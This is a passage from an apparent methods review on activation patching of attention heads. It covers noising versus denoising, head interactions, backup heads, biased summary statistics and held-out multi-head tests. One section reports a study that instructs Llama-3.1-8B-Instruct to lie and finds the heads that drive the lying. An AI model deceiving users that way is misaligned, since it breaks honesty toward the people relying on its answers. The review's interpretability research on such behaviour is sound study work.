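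This explanation goes a little beyond the published analysis, but two results support it. Once the researchers had noised all three name movers, also noising head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 0.27 instead of raising it by 1.25, so the head's opposition depends heavily on the name movers.

In the other result, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*) switched off the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most directly to the right name. Other parts of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads that suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this by subtracting less, and other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51. A negative interaction can therefore arise without any spare head taking over.

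### When the two rankings agree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the full rankings from noising and denoising with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical. These are the results for GPT-2 small.

| Task | Change to the clean prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | 0.919 |
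| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three new random names | 0.509 |

With random names, the correlation on IOI fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. As in the Llama-3.1-70B comparison, heads with tiny effects may explain part of this, but the disagreement in GPT-2 small clearly includes the top-ranked heads.

The researchers attribute the high correlations to smaller interactions, because swapping two names moves the activations a shorter distance than replacing all the names does. This explanation fits their theory, but symmetry could also produce the high correlations.

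Swapping the names in an IOI prompt gives another valid IOI prompt, so either one can serve as the clean prompt. Exchanging their roles turns the denoised run into the noised run and changes the logit difference from "Mary" minus "John" to "John" minus "Mary". The denoising effect in one direction therefore equals the noising effect in the other, and the interaction has the opposite sign. If a batch contains every pair in both directions, the average interaction is zero, however large it is on each pair. A batch with randomly drawn names would come close to this balance.

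In the toy circuit, such an average hides the difference between AND and OR arrangements. Suppose the model answers "Mary" only if heads A and B both signal "Mary", and otherwise answers "John". With "Mary" as the clean answer, this is an AND. With "John" as the clean answer, the same mechanism is an OR, because either head signaling "John" is enough to produce that answer. The average effect over both directions is 0.5 for both noising and denoising.

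This is a side effect of Nanda's otherwise sensible suggestion to use each pair in both directions. The resulting head effect is the average of the noising and denoising effects, and agreement between the two doesn't show whether the heads interact. A researcher has to check for interactions pair by pair.

Although agreement is better with swapped names, the noising ranking then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with random names. The repeated name probably stays in the same position after the swap, so the output of heads that encode its position would change little.

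### Backup heads

Backup heads are the best-known reason single-head tests fail. Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once and expected the model to fail at IOI, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They then looked for heads that had begun to affect the output directly and labeled the eight strongest backup name movers. Four behaved much like the name movers, and the other four had more mixed attention patterns.

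Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a model and could lead it to develop backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that one attention layer compensated for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout, which is evidence against dropout as the full explanation.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates, which would mean that denoising finds them and noising misses them. This prediction holds fairly well for the four heads that resemble name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising.

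But an OR gate needs two heads that are both active on the clean prompt, and a true backup is inactive until another head fails. Denoising the backup copies its inactive output into the corrupted run, and noising it replaces that output with another irrelevant one, so both effects and the interaction are zero.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head using any score based on testing heads individually in the intact model. It therefore measures each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again with the name movers removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. The probability that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head was 0.941 with this method and 0.665 with the best score from the intact model, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

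When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, whose removal did about as much harm, the figure fell from 0.941 to about 0.40, so the method was not simply responding to damage. But 0.941 makes the ranking look cleaner than it is, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, a stricter measure of how many of the top heads are real backups, was 0.557. The researcher also has to know which heads to remove first.

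Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight backups are not all the same kind of head. Removing the name movers raised the noising effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 logits, as expected of a backup. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the effects of three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) changed by at most 0.02.

The group test doesn't support the idea that those three heads stand in for the name movers, even though all three have negative interactions. A head's interaction shows that its effect depends on the rest of the model, but not which other heads it depends on.

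Compensation also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues switched off enough heads in several Pythia models to remove 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up for all of this and slightly more. The 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits. They set the heads' outputs to zero instead of patching them, but the result is a reason not to compare noising effects across models of different sizes, because the same direct contribution can look negligible in one and important in another.

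### Head effects do not add up

A table of head effects invites the reader to add them. For two heads noised together, the correct sum has a third term:

joint loss = loss from A + loss from B + cross-interaction

In the AND toy, noising either head lowers the output by 1 and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In the OR toy, noising either head has no effect and noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. These signs are the reverse of those for the interaction term. The interaction term compares a head's effect when the rest is clean with its effect when the rest is corrupted, whereas the cross-interaction measures how a head's effect changes after another head has been noised.

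In the Greater-Than task, for example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that switching off one early MLP reduced performance by 0.374 and switching off another reduced it by 0.517, which adds up to 0.891. Switching off both reduced it by 1.107, so each MLP partly compensates when the other is off.

With more heads, every pair, group of three, and larger group has its own cross-interaction. In GPT-2 small, noising all 26 heads of the IOI circuit together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while their individual noising effects add up to about 5.66.

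Noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by only 3.68, which is less than noising just the 26 heads in the circuit. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few extreme prompts do not explain it.

The difference comes from the other 118 heads. Noising them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so on balance they helped. When the circuit was already noised, noising them too raised the logit difference by 1.08, so on balance they had been pushing towards the wrong name. A single number therefore can't describe their effect in both situations.

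A claim about a set of heads therefore needs a test of the whole set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* patches its candidate sets jointly in both directions, so its scores include the interactions within each set.

### Running both directions

After a denoising batch, a researcher already has three of the four runs needed for each interaction. For 500 pairs in GPT-2 small, adding the noised runs raises the total from 73,000 to 145,000 forward passes.

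Chen and colleagues sort the connections in a circuit by comparing two circuits of the same size, one built by noising and the other by denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

They checked the labels by removing connections that lead into the same component. For AND, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR, removing one did very little. For ADDER, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. On IOI, the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. This would be expected if a model needs several steps and has more than one head for some of them.

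The labels depend on the cut-off. If the two circuits have the same number of connections, the number of AND connections must equal the number of OR connections, so this method can't show which is more common. A connection with a moderate effect in both directions may also narrowly meet the cut-off for one circuit and miss it for the other.

Some studies combine the directions into one score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched whole attention layers on 71 pairs and ranked the layers by the average of their noising and denoising scores. The top two layers had much higher noising scores than denoising scores, so averaging over 71 pairs had not removed the asymmetry. The combined score is useful for a first search because it includes components that show an effect in either direction. But it equals the denoising effect plus half the interaction,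 and would be 0.5 for all three toy arrangements.

### Interaction as a finding

If a head's importance depends on the state of every other head, and there are too many combinations to test, no list of important heads seems trustworthy. One could take this as a reason to give up on measuring head effects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues reject this conclusion and treat the interaction as a diagnostic, much as epidemiologists do. In one study of a stomach infection, drinking alcohol appeared to raise the risk for younger people and lower it for older people. An average over all ages would hide this difference, which is worth knowing.

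For IOI heads, the combination of denoising effect and interaction gives a rough indication of a head's role.

| Denoising effect | Interaction | Typical heads |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Name movers and the backups that resemble them |
| Near zero | Positive | Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads |
| Negative | Positive | Negative name movers |

On this view, how much weight each ranking deserves depends on the research question. A researcher looking for heads that carry the answer should give more weight to denoising, and one who wants to know what would break the behaviour should give more weight to noising. If a head has a large effect in both directions and a small interaction on individual pairs, its effect depends little on the choice of direction.

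This reply is convincing about the measurements, but using the interaction to identify roles is harder. The researchers could match the patterns to roles because Wang and colleagues had already identified those roles by testing groups of heads. In a model whose heads have less distinct roles, the interaction could combine several relationships.

Even on IOI, interactions with the same sign can have different causes. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions. Noising head 8.6 first makes the induction heads matter less, because 8.6 passes their information on. It also halves the harm done by 10.7, a negative name mover, from 1.25 logits to 0.62, probably because the name movers then promote "Mary" less strongly and 10.7 has less to oppose. Only the induction heads are in an AND arrangement with 8.6, and distinguishing the two cases required testing two heads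 at a time.

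## Summary statistics: what the best and mean head effects show

A denoising sweep of GPT-2 small produces 144 head effects for a task. Some are positive, some are negative, and most are close to zero. To compare tasks or models, a researcher may summarize these effects by their largest value (the best head effect) or their average (the mean head effect). Both numbers depend on how many heads the model has, and the best head effect also depends on how many prompt pairs the researcher used.

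### The formulas, and when to take the maximum

Let e_hi be the effect of head h on prompt pair i, with H heads and N pairs. Then

effect of head h: ē_h = (1/N) Σ_i e_hi

best head effect = max_h ē_h

mean head effect = (1/H) Σ_h ē_h

The mean head effect is the average of every entry in the table, so averaging over heads or pairs first gives the same result. The order matters for the best head effect, which is the largest of the heads' averages over pairs. Suppose one head has effects of 0.6 and 0 on two pairs, and another has effects of 0 and 0.6. Each head averages 0.3, so the best head effect is 0.3. Taking the largest effect on each pair and then averaging gives 0.6. In the invented table for heads A, B and C, the two calculations give 0.16 and 0.21.

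The lower number is how much a researcher could restore by patching the same head on every prompt. The higher one is how much they could restore by choosing a head separately for each prompt, after seeing the results. A large gap between them may mean that different heads matter on different prompts, but noise also produces a gap. Even if no head has any average effect, the best result on each pair is still positive, and averaging over more pairs doesn't shrink it, because the researcher picks whichever head happened to score highest on each pair.

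The order also matters when a study covers several tasks. *Causality ≠ Invariance* averages each head's effect over all its datasets. A head that restores 0.6 on one of ten datasets and nothing on the others then scores 0.06, less than a head that restores 0.1 on all ten. This is reasonable in a search for heads with a general role, but it would hide most heads that matter for only a few datasets.

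### Why the best head effect is too high

The best head effect is biased upward because the researcher uses the same data to choose the head and to estimate its effect. If two heads both have a true effect of 0.20, sampling error will make one of them look better in any given batch, and the researcher will report that one. The reported estimate will therefore be above 0.20 on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, derives it from Jensen's inequality. Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so for two estimates m₁ and m₂ with true values μ₁ and μ₂,

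E[max(m₁, m₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

where E is the average over repeated experiments.

With 144 heads, the bias can be large. If no head has any effect on average, and the errors are normal and independent across heads, the expected best head effect is about 2.6 standard errors. If the standard deviation across pairs is 0.10, the expected best effect is 0.26 with one pair and 0.026 with 100 pairs.

A recovery of 0.26 would be a strong and real result for that one pair, but it would be wrong to treat it as an estimate of the head's effect on the task, which is zero in this example.

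Real sweeps usually have less bias than this because all the heads are tested on the same pairs, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. An error that raises every head equally does not favour any of them. If the errors of any two heads have correlation ρ, the expected best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces 2.6 standard errors to about 1.9.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the bias also depends on how close the other heads' effects are to the largest. With independent errors, the bias is about 0.6 standard errors when two heads are tied for the largest true effect, and about 1.5 when ten are tied. It is almost zero when one head is far ahead of the rest, because noise is unlikely to change which head ranks first.

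Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give an example in which one head clearly has the largest effect. They compared three Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning. They ran both versions of each model on the same text and copied one head's output at a time from the trained version into the original. They then measured how far each copied output moved the original's internal activations towards the model's reasoning mode, as a share of the shift that training had caused. This resembles a denoising sweep, but uses two versions of a model instead of two prompts.

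When the heads were ranked on 30 texts, the best effects in the three models were 44%, 37% and 54%, and the second-best were 26%, 17% and 30%. On 60 other texts, the same top heads scored 44%, 37% and 56%, so selecting the top heads had caused no visible bias, as expected with leads of about 20 percentage points. However, all 90 texts were answers to problems from one mathematics competition, so the check does not show that the same heads would have the largest effects on other material.

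### The wrong head and the wrong number

*Valuing Winners* distinguishes two errors that selection can cause. Suppose heads D and E have true effects of 0.20 and 0.17, but a batch gives estimates of 0.18 for D and 0.21 for E. The researcher then reports head E, with a best head effect of 0.21.

Compared with the true best effect on the task, which is 0.20, this is only 0.01 too high. Compared with head E's own true effect, it is 0.04 too high. The difference of 0.03 is the regret, the amount lost by choosing E over D:

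error for the chosen head − error for the task's best = regret

A best head effect can be fairly accurate for the task but misleading about the head it is reported for. The error of 0.01 matters to a researcher comparing how strong the best head is on two tasks, while the error of 0.04 matters to one who plans to study head E.

*MUSE* (2025), another paper on experiments with many treatments, describes shrinkage as a partial correction and selective inference as a way to build valid intervals that account for the selection. Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when the estimates are noisy. Applied with the same strength to every head, it suits many similar effects better than one real outlier among a hundred zeros, where it could shrink the outlier too much. Scoring the chosen head on new pairs avoids the problem with fewer assumptions.

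### Models with more heads

The maximum tends to be higher when there are more candidates. The table gives the expected best head effect when no head has any effect, assuming independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs.

| Heads tested | Expected best, in standard errors | From 1 pair | From 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 (GPT-2 small) | 2.6 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 1,152 (Qwen3-8B) | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
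| 5,120 (Llama-3.1-70B) | 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.037 |

The increase is slow, but it always gives the model with more heads a higher expected best. The expected best also rises within one model if a researcher tests every head at every token position. GPT-2 small with 15 positions has 2,160 candidates, which raises the expected best from 2.6 to about 3.5 standard errors.

The mean head effect moves in the opposite direction. If ten heads restore 0.10 each and the others have no effect, the mean is 0.007 in a model with 144 heads and 0.0002 in one with 5,120. The larger model appears to depend less on its heads, even though ten heads have the same effects in both.

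### What the mean hides

The mean head effect has no selection bias because it includes every head. But very different lists of head effects can have the same mean. Here are three invented lists for a model with 144 heads.

| Head effects | Best | Mean | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head at 0.72, 143 at 0 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| All 144 heads at 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
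| One at 0.72, one at −0.72, 142 at 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.010 |

In the top row, dilution hides a head that restores most of the behaviour by itself, and in the bottom row, cancellation hides two such heads. Cancellation is a practical concern on IOI, where the denoising effect was 2.6 logits for the strongest name mover and −1.6 for the strongest negative name mover.

Averaging absolute effects prevents the cancellation but counts noise as a positive effect, as it does with pair effects. If a head has no effect, the absolute value of its estimated effect still averages about 0.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 100 pairs, that is 0.008, more than the real mean of 0.005 in the middle row.

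A better measure of concentration uses the squares of the head effects:

effective number of heads = (Σ_h |ē_h|)² / Σ_h ē_h²

The effective number is 1 for the top row, 144 for the middle row and 2 for the bottom row. Noise distorts this measure too. A list of 144 pure noise values has an effective number of about 92, so a high value is meaningful only if the head effects are well above their standard errors.

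The ratio of the best head effect to the mean is an unreliable measure of concentration when positive and negative effects nearly cancel, because the mean is then close to zero.

### Why the mean times the number of heads is not a total

The mean head effect multiplied by the number of heads equals the sum of the individual head effects. As with the IOI heads, this sum differs from the effect of patching all the heads together, and the results from Zhu and colleagues show how large the difference can be. The last column gives their published sum divided by the number of heads they patched.

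| Model | Heads patched | Best | Most negative | Sum of all | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 864 | 44% | −8% | 250% | 0.29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 864 | 37% | −14% | 170% | 0.20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 336 | 54% | −35% | −40% | −0.12% |

The full shift is 100% by definition, so none of these sums can be read as a total. The smallest model has the highest best head effect but a negative mean effect. Ranking the three models by best head effect gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by mean effect.

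Sums above 100% can arise even if the model is linear. Suppose head A sends a signal to a later head B, which passes it to the output. Denoising A restores the signal, because B then receives it. Denoising B also restores it, because B's clean output contains what A sent. Each head has an effect of 100%, so the sum is 200%, but patching both restores the same signal only once. A chain of five such heads would give a sum of 500%.

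Interactions between heads cause further discrepancies, so *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does not assume that its summed head scores equal the effect of the intervention.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how a language model trades off pain and pleasure, reports a small mismatch of this kind in one layer. Ablating head 0, 1 or 3 left the margin between two answers unchanged, and ablating head 2 raised it by 0.063, but ablating all 16 heads lowered it by 0.063. This is weak evidence because the published effects all appear to be multiples of 1/16. The model probably rounded its scores to that precision, in which case each change is a single rounding step and an "unchanged" margin may hide a real effect. Rounding matters little for a large best head effect, but it can seriously distort the mean of small ones.

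### Similar peaks, different consequences

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that reads table rows of numbers with known answers and predicts the answer for a new row. The part they tested has three attention heads in each of 18 layers. In one task, the right answer was a × b + c. They shifted the input values to create corrupted runs, then denoised one head at a time on 512 samples. They also ablated each head separately in normal runs.

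The heads in every layer are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The highest effect for each number across all layers is reported in standard deviations, with its layer in brackets.

| Head number | Highest denoising effect | Highest ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (layer 13) | 0.015 (layer 13) |
| 1 | 0.196 (layer 12) | 0.016 (layer 12) |
| 2 | 0.228 (layer 6) | 0.076 (layer 0) |

The three heads have nearly equal denoising peaks, but head 2's ablation peak is about five times as high as the other two. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this ablation peak, which was 0.078 with 64 samples and 0.076 with 512.

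Gupta, Kumar and colleagues conclude that head 2 is most necessary at layer 0 and most restorable at layer 6. But heads that share a number in different layers are normally separate components with their own weights. The bottom row therefore combines the denoising effect of one head with the ablation effect of another, and doesn't show whether removing the layer 6 head would do any harm. Listing both effects for each of the 54 heads would show this.

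The researchers also patched the whole residual stream after each layer in turn, which restored about 100% every time. These 18 patches add up to about 1,800%, an extreme case of counting the same signal repeatedly. A high mean over layers therefore does not show that every layer contributes a large share.

Their other task asked for the square of the sum of 50 numbers. Head 0 in layer 5 had the highest positive recovery, at 13.2%. The two largest effects in absolute value were negative, at −25.5% for head 1 in layer 17 and −18.5% for head 2 in layer 13. The "best head" by signed effect therefore differs from the best head by absolute effect, and patching the latter makes the corrupted run worse.

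The researchers first corrupted the inputs for this task by replacing 25 of the 50 numbers with random ones. The average gap between clean and corrupted predictions was only about −0.05, compared with −1.81 for the shifted inputs. Some heads appeared to have large recoveries, but these peaks changed with the random seed, and they rightly set the results aside. Dividing by such a small gap inflates the results, and taking the maximum makes this worse because it selects the most inflated one.

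### A low average with full recovery

An average over layers can mislead in the same way as an average over heads. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) patched the whole residual stream at one layer at a time, so the results are about layers, not heads. The study used function vectors, which Nadaf made by averaging a model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average on prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task.

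The patches swapped activations between a run steered with a vector from a matching prompt template and a run steered with one from a different template. "Recovery" here means the share of patched outputs that were correct, not the share of the gap between the two runs that was closed. Mean recovery across all layers and cases was between 0.10 and 0.30 in six models. In four of these models the median was 0, so at least half of their results were complete failures.

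Mean recovery was 0.2, but recovery varied widely between tasks. Several tasks reached full recovery at some layer, and forming the past tense did so in five of the six models. Reversing the sentiment of a sentence had zero recovery at every layer in all five models tested.

The mean is also a poor basis for comparing models. Nadaf found a mean of 0.295 for the instruction-tuned Llama and 0.101 for the instruction-tuned Gemma, and suggests that Llama concentrates the effect at particular layers while Gemma spreads it out. But averaging each task's best recovery gives about 0.59 for Llama and 0.49 for Gemma, so the overall mean is about half the average best for Llama and about a fifth for Gemma. If Gemma spread its effect over many layers, its mean should be closer to its best. It is more likely that patching worked for Gemma at fewer layers, or for fewer pairs of templates.

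The best values also need caution. They all match multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each result comes from 15 test examples, not the 50 given in the paper. If so, a layer with a true accuracy of 85% would get all 15 right about 9% of the time, and a search over 32 or 42 layers gives this many chances to happen. Some of the perfect recoveries may therefore be good but imperfect.

Nadaf interprets low recovery as a sign that a task has no localised computation to recover. Recovery can be low even when the vector works. For translation from English to Spanish, the vectors reached at least 90% accuracy with the best template in four models, but the best recovery in any model was 0.20. A low maximum shows only that this patch, at these layers, did not restore the behaviour.

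### Three candidates for the top head in one layer

Which head ranks best can also depend on what a researcher replaces its output with. In an informal experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a researcher looked for the head responsible for one feature found with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. This feature was active when a word appeared for the second time, as in "Never stop. Never break."

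On 2,000 sequences with a repeated token, the experimenter ablated one head at a time and measured how the feature's activation changed. Zero ablation replaced the head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaced it with its average over the same sequences.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

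Head 3 looks like the main source of the feature with zero ablation, but with mean ablation head 2 has the largest effect, in the opposite direction, and none of these heads appears to support the feature. The average over the four heads also changes sign, from −22% to about +7%. Head 6 has the largest effect in the layer on a third measure, the model's accuracy at repeating the right token.

The experimenter nearly reported head 3 as a clear result before trying the other method. The confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 did not overlap under zero ablation, so a larger batch would have confirmed the ranking without exposing the problem. The effect sizes come from one run, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a disagreement this large.

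The experimenter trusts mean ablation more than zero ablation, fairly objecting that a head almost never outputs exactly zero in normal use and that the model may react unpredictably when it does. But an average output keeps whatever the prompts share, and every sequence here contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals that a token is a repeat, mean ablation would leave that signal in place, so head 3 might drive the feature after all. Averaging the head's output over the matched sequences without repetition, which the experimenter had already built, would help settle the question.

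### What each summary supports

Pinier and colleagues distinguish three easily confused questions about a head: whether its output represents the pattern in the prompt, whether restoring that output makes the correct answer more likely, and whether removing it changes what the model does. The best denoising effect is evidence only about the second question.

In one training condition in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), restoring the keys and values of the whole second attention layer brought accuracy on a copying task back to its clean-run level. Removing that layer's attention from clean runs left performance largely intact, so the layer was sufficient for the task but not necessary.

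| Question | Best head effect | Mean head effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is a head necessary? | Does not show this. The model may manage without the best head. | Does not show this. Necessary heads can have denoising effects near zero. |
| What does a head do? | Identifies a candidate for further tests, but not its function. | Identifies no head. |
| Do a few heads carry the effect? | Only in combination with the other head effects. | Cannot distinguish one large effect from many small ones. |
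| Which of two tasks has larger effects? | Useful if the heads, pairs, noise, metric and corruption are comparable. | Useful for the average head under a comparable metric and corruption, but not for the total. |

Comparing best head effects between tasks can mislead when the batch sizes differ. Suppose one task has a best head effect of 0.12 from 10 pairs and another has 0.08 from 500. If each head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across pairs and none of the 144 heads has a real effect, noise alone would produce a best effect of about 0.08 on the smaller batch and 0.01 on the larger one. The second task therefore has much better evidence of a real head effect, despite its lower score. Using the same number of pairs for each task helps, but noise will still inflate the best effect more on a noisier task.

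### What to report beside them

The most useful addition to the best and mean effects is the full list of signed head effects. A plot of all 144 values in order shows whether one head has a much larger effect than the rest, whether several are nearly tied, and how large the negative effects are. A heat map also works if its colours distinguish negative values from zero.

Each summary statistic needs a confidence interval. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, chooses heads using one set of pairs and scores them once on another. To estimate the interval, it resamples the second set 2,000 times, keeping the two directions of each pair together.

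For the mean head effect, the interval should also come from the spread across pairs, because the heads share the same prompts. The researcher averages over heads within each pair and treats these averages as the data. In the table for heads A, B and C, the three pair averages are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.07, so the mean is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.01. A standard error that treated the nine entries as independent would not measure the spread across pairs.

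The ordinary interval for one head is too optimistic for the winner. Resampling the pairs and picking the best head again each time does not fix this, because every resample adds new noise for the maximum to exploit. A sign-flip test at least checks whether the best head effect is higher than chance would produce:

1. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, reverse the sign of every attention head's effect on that pair.
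2. Average over pairs and record the best head effect.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

Reversing the signs of all the effects on a pair together preserves the correlations between attention heads, and the test needs no new patched runs. For 144 independent heads, 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is about 0.034. The test assumes that without a real effect, positive and negative effects of the same size would be equally likely. It doesn't correct the estimated size of the top head's effect.

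Split-half agreement shows how stable the whole list is. The researcher divides the pairs into two random halves, computes the head effects in each and compares them. If their correlation is r, the estimated reliability of the averages from the full batch is

2r / (1 + r)

so a correlation of 0.80 between halves implies about 0.89 for the full batch. Repeating the split many times avoids depending on one lucky division.

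A Pearson correlation can overstate the agreement between the two halves, and a Spearman correlation can understate it, as in the comparison of patching methods on Llama-3.1-70B. The overlap between the top ten heads in each half is easier to interpret, and two random sets of ten from 144 heads would share only 0.7 on average.

A random split puts similar sentences in both halves, so it mainly tests for sampling error. Putting all the pairs from a template in the same half also tests whether the top heads depend on the wording of the prompts.

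## Held-out and multi-head tests of the selected heads

Split-half agreement shows whether a ranking of heads is stable, but not how strongly the top heads act together on new prompts. Single-head effects don't sum to their joint effect, so a researcher has to measure it by patching the selected heads together, using prompt pairs that played no part in the selection.

### Three sets of prompt pairs

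A researcher who selects heads has to decide which ones rank highest and how many of them to keep. Either decision can exploit luck in the data, so a careful design uses separate prompt pairs for each step:

1. On the discovery pairs, patch every head by itself and rank the heads by their average effects.
2. On the validation pairs, patch the top heads together in sets of increasing size, and choose a size by a rule fixed beforehand.
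3. On the held-out pairs, patch the chosen set once and report the result.

Using the same pairs for two steps would bring back the winner's curse, because heads or set sizes that did well by luck would look good again. Held-out pairs are also valid for only one test, because a researcher who changes the set of heads after a poor result and scores it again on the same pairs is using them as validation pairs.

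*How VLMs Plan What's Next* follows this design with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Each image is a row of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The language part of the model has 1,152 heads. The researchers ranked them on 200 discovery pairs, then tested sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads (256 in one search) on 100 validation pairs. They chose the smallest set that changed the answer to the predicted letter in at least 80% of cases, or the best set if none reached 80%. They then scored the chosen sets on 500 held-out pairs.

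The search found three main groups of heads. Binding heads work at the word "star" and find the panel that contains the star. Relay heads carry that panel's location to the last token of the prompt, where gaze heads use it to read the letter. The patches moved a location from one run to another, so the researchers predicted that the model would read the letter in a different panel.

| Patched activations | Heads | Predicted letter | Random heads |
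|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the binding heads | 16 | 85.9% | at most 0.1% |
| Values that the relay heads read | 16 | 87.5% | at most 0.1% |
| Queries of the gaze heads | 32 | 74.0% | 0.0% |

Each random head came from the same layer as the selected head it replaced. The location is available only at certain depths, so random heads drawn from the whole model would be too weak a baseline.

Beating random heads at 0.1% shows only that the selected set is unusual. Comparing it with a set chosen by another sensible method is a stronger test. Earlier work had ranked this model's heads by how much they attend to the part of an image that the model is describing. The top 100 heads in that ranking moved the answer in 64.2% of cases, ten points less than the 32 gaze heads. The earlier ranking used comic strips, but repeating it on the panel images gave a similar result, 63.3% for the top 32 heads.

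The validation and held-out results also suggest how much the selection inflated the scores. For this task, the rule also required the heads from the earlier ranking to turn their attention to the expected panel in at least 80% of cases. A set of eight heads whose queries carry the requested shape met both requirements on the validation pairs, with 83.5% for the letter and 80.5% for attention, but scored 81.0% and 73.3% on the held-out pairs. Sampling error in the small validation set probably explains part of the drop, but a drop is expected when a rule accepts the first set to meet a threshold.

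### Recovery curves

Patching the top head, then the top two, the top three and so on gives a curve of joint effect against the number of heads. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) plotted this curve for lying in *Representations in Motion*. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to be honest or to lie when asked whether statements were true or false. In each condition, they subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get a direction in the residual stream. The two directions are roughly parallel in the earlier layers, but in later layers the direction from the lying runs rotates until it points almost the opposite way.

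To test whether the heads that cause lying also produce this rotation, the researchers patched mean activations from lying runs into honest runs, using 20 instructions to lie and up to 100 examples for each. Most heads had little or no effect individually, and only a handful in the middle layers had a large one. They then patched the top k heads together, for k from 1 to 30. A handful of heads produced most of the change in behaviour, and the rotation increased along with it. Patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect on either.

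Yang and colleagues conclude that the rotation and the behaviour probably share a cause, but acknowledge that the result does not show that rotation makes the model lie. Their behavioural measure divides the change in the logit difference by the honest run's logit difference, so a value of 1 means that the model has stopped preferring the right answer, not that it lies as firmly as when instructed to. In the main text, they do not mention using separate examples to rank and score the heads, so the curve may be slightly too high. But luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the ranked heads and random ones.

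A steep curve is good evidence that a few heads are enough to cause most of an effect. If 144 heads contributed equally and their effects added up, patching the top ten would restore only about 7% of the effect. But a steep curve does not show that the remaining heads lack the same information. In an OR arrangement, where either of two groups of heads is enough to cause the effect, patching the second group instead could produce the same curve.

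The choice of metric can also make a curve look steeper than it is. Suppose the corrupted run favours the wrong answer by 4.5 logits, and patching each of ten heads adds one logit in favour of the right answer. A curve that counts right answers jumps from 0% to 100% when the researcher adds the fifth head, although all ten heads contribute equally. A curve of the logit difference would be a straight line. The percentage of changed answers is therefore a poor measure of how concentrated the effect is in a few heads, though it works well for checking whether a patch changes behaviour.

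On the validation pairs, patching the queries of the top eight gaze heads moved the answer in 68.5% of cases, and every set size from 16 to 256 moved it in 73.5% to 76.5%. Because the curve levels off, adding more heads from the ranking would not move the answer in the remaining quarter of cases. A curve can also overshoot the clean result, as it did with eight heads in the label-fixation experiment.

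### Choosing the heads as a set

Adding heads in order of their individual effects can produce a set of redundant heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* avoids this by testing each candidate together with the heads already in the set. It uses Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, and prompts containing 200 B and C symbols in varying proportions, followed by 50 As. The researchers compared prompts with 150 Bs and 50 Cs to prompts with 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and measured the change in the model's preference between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is correct, so the target is only the model's response to the counts.

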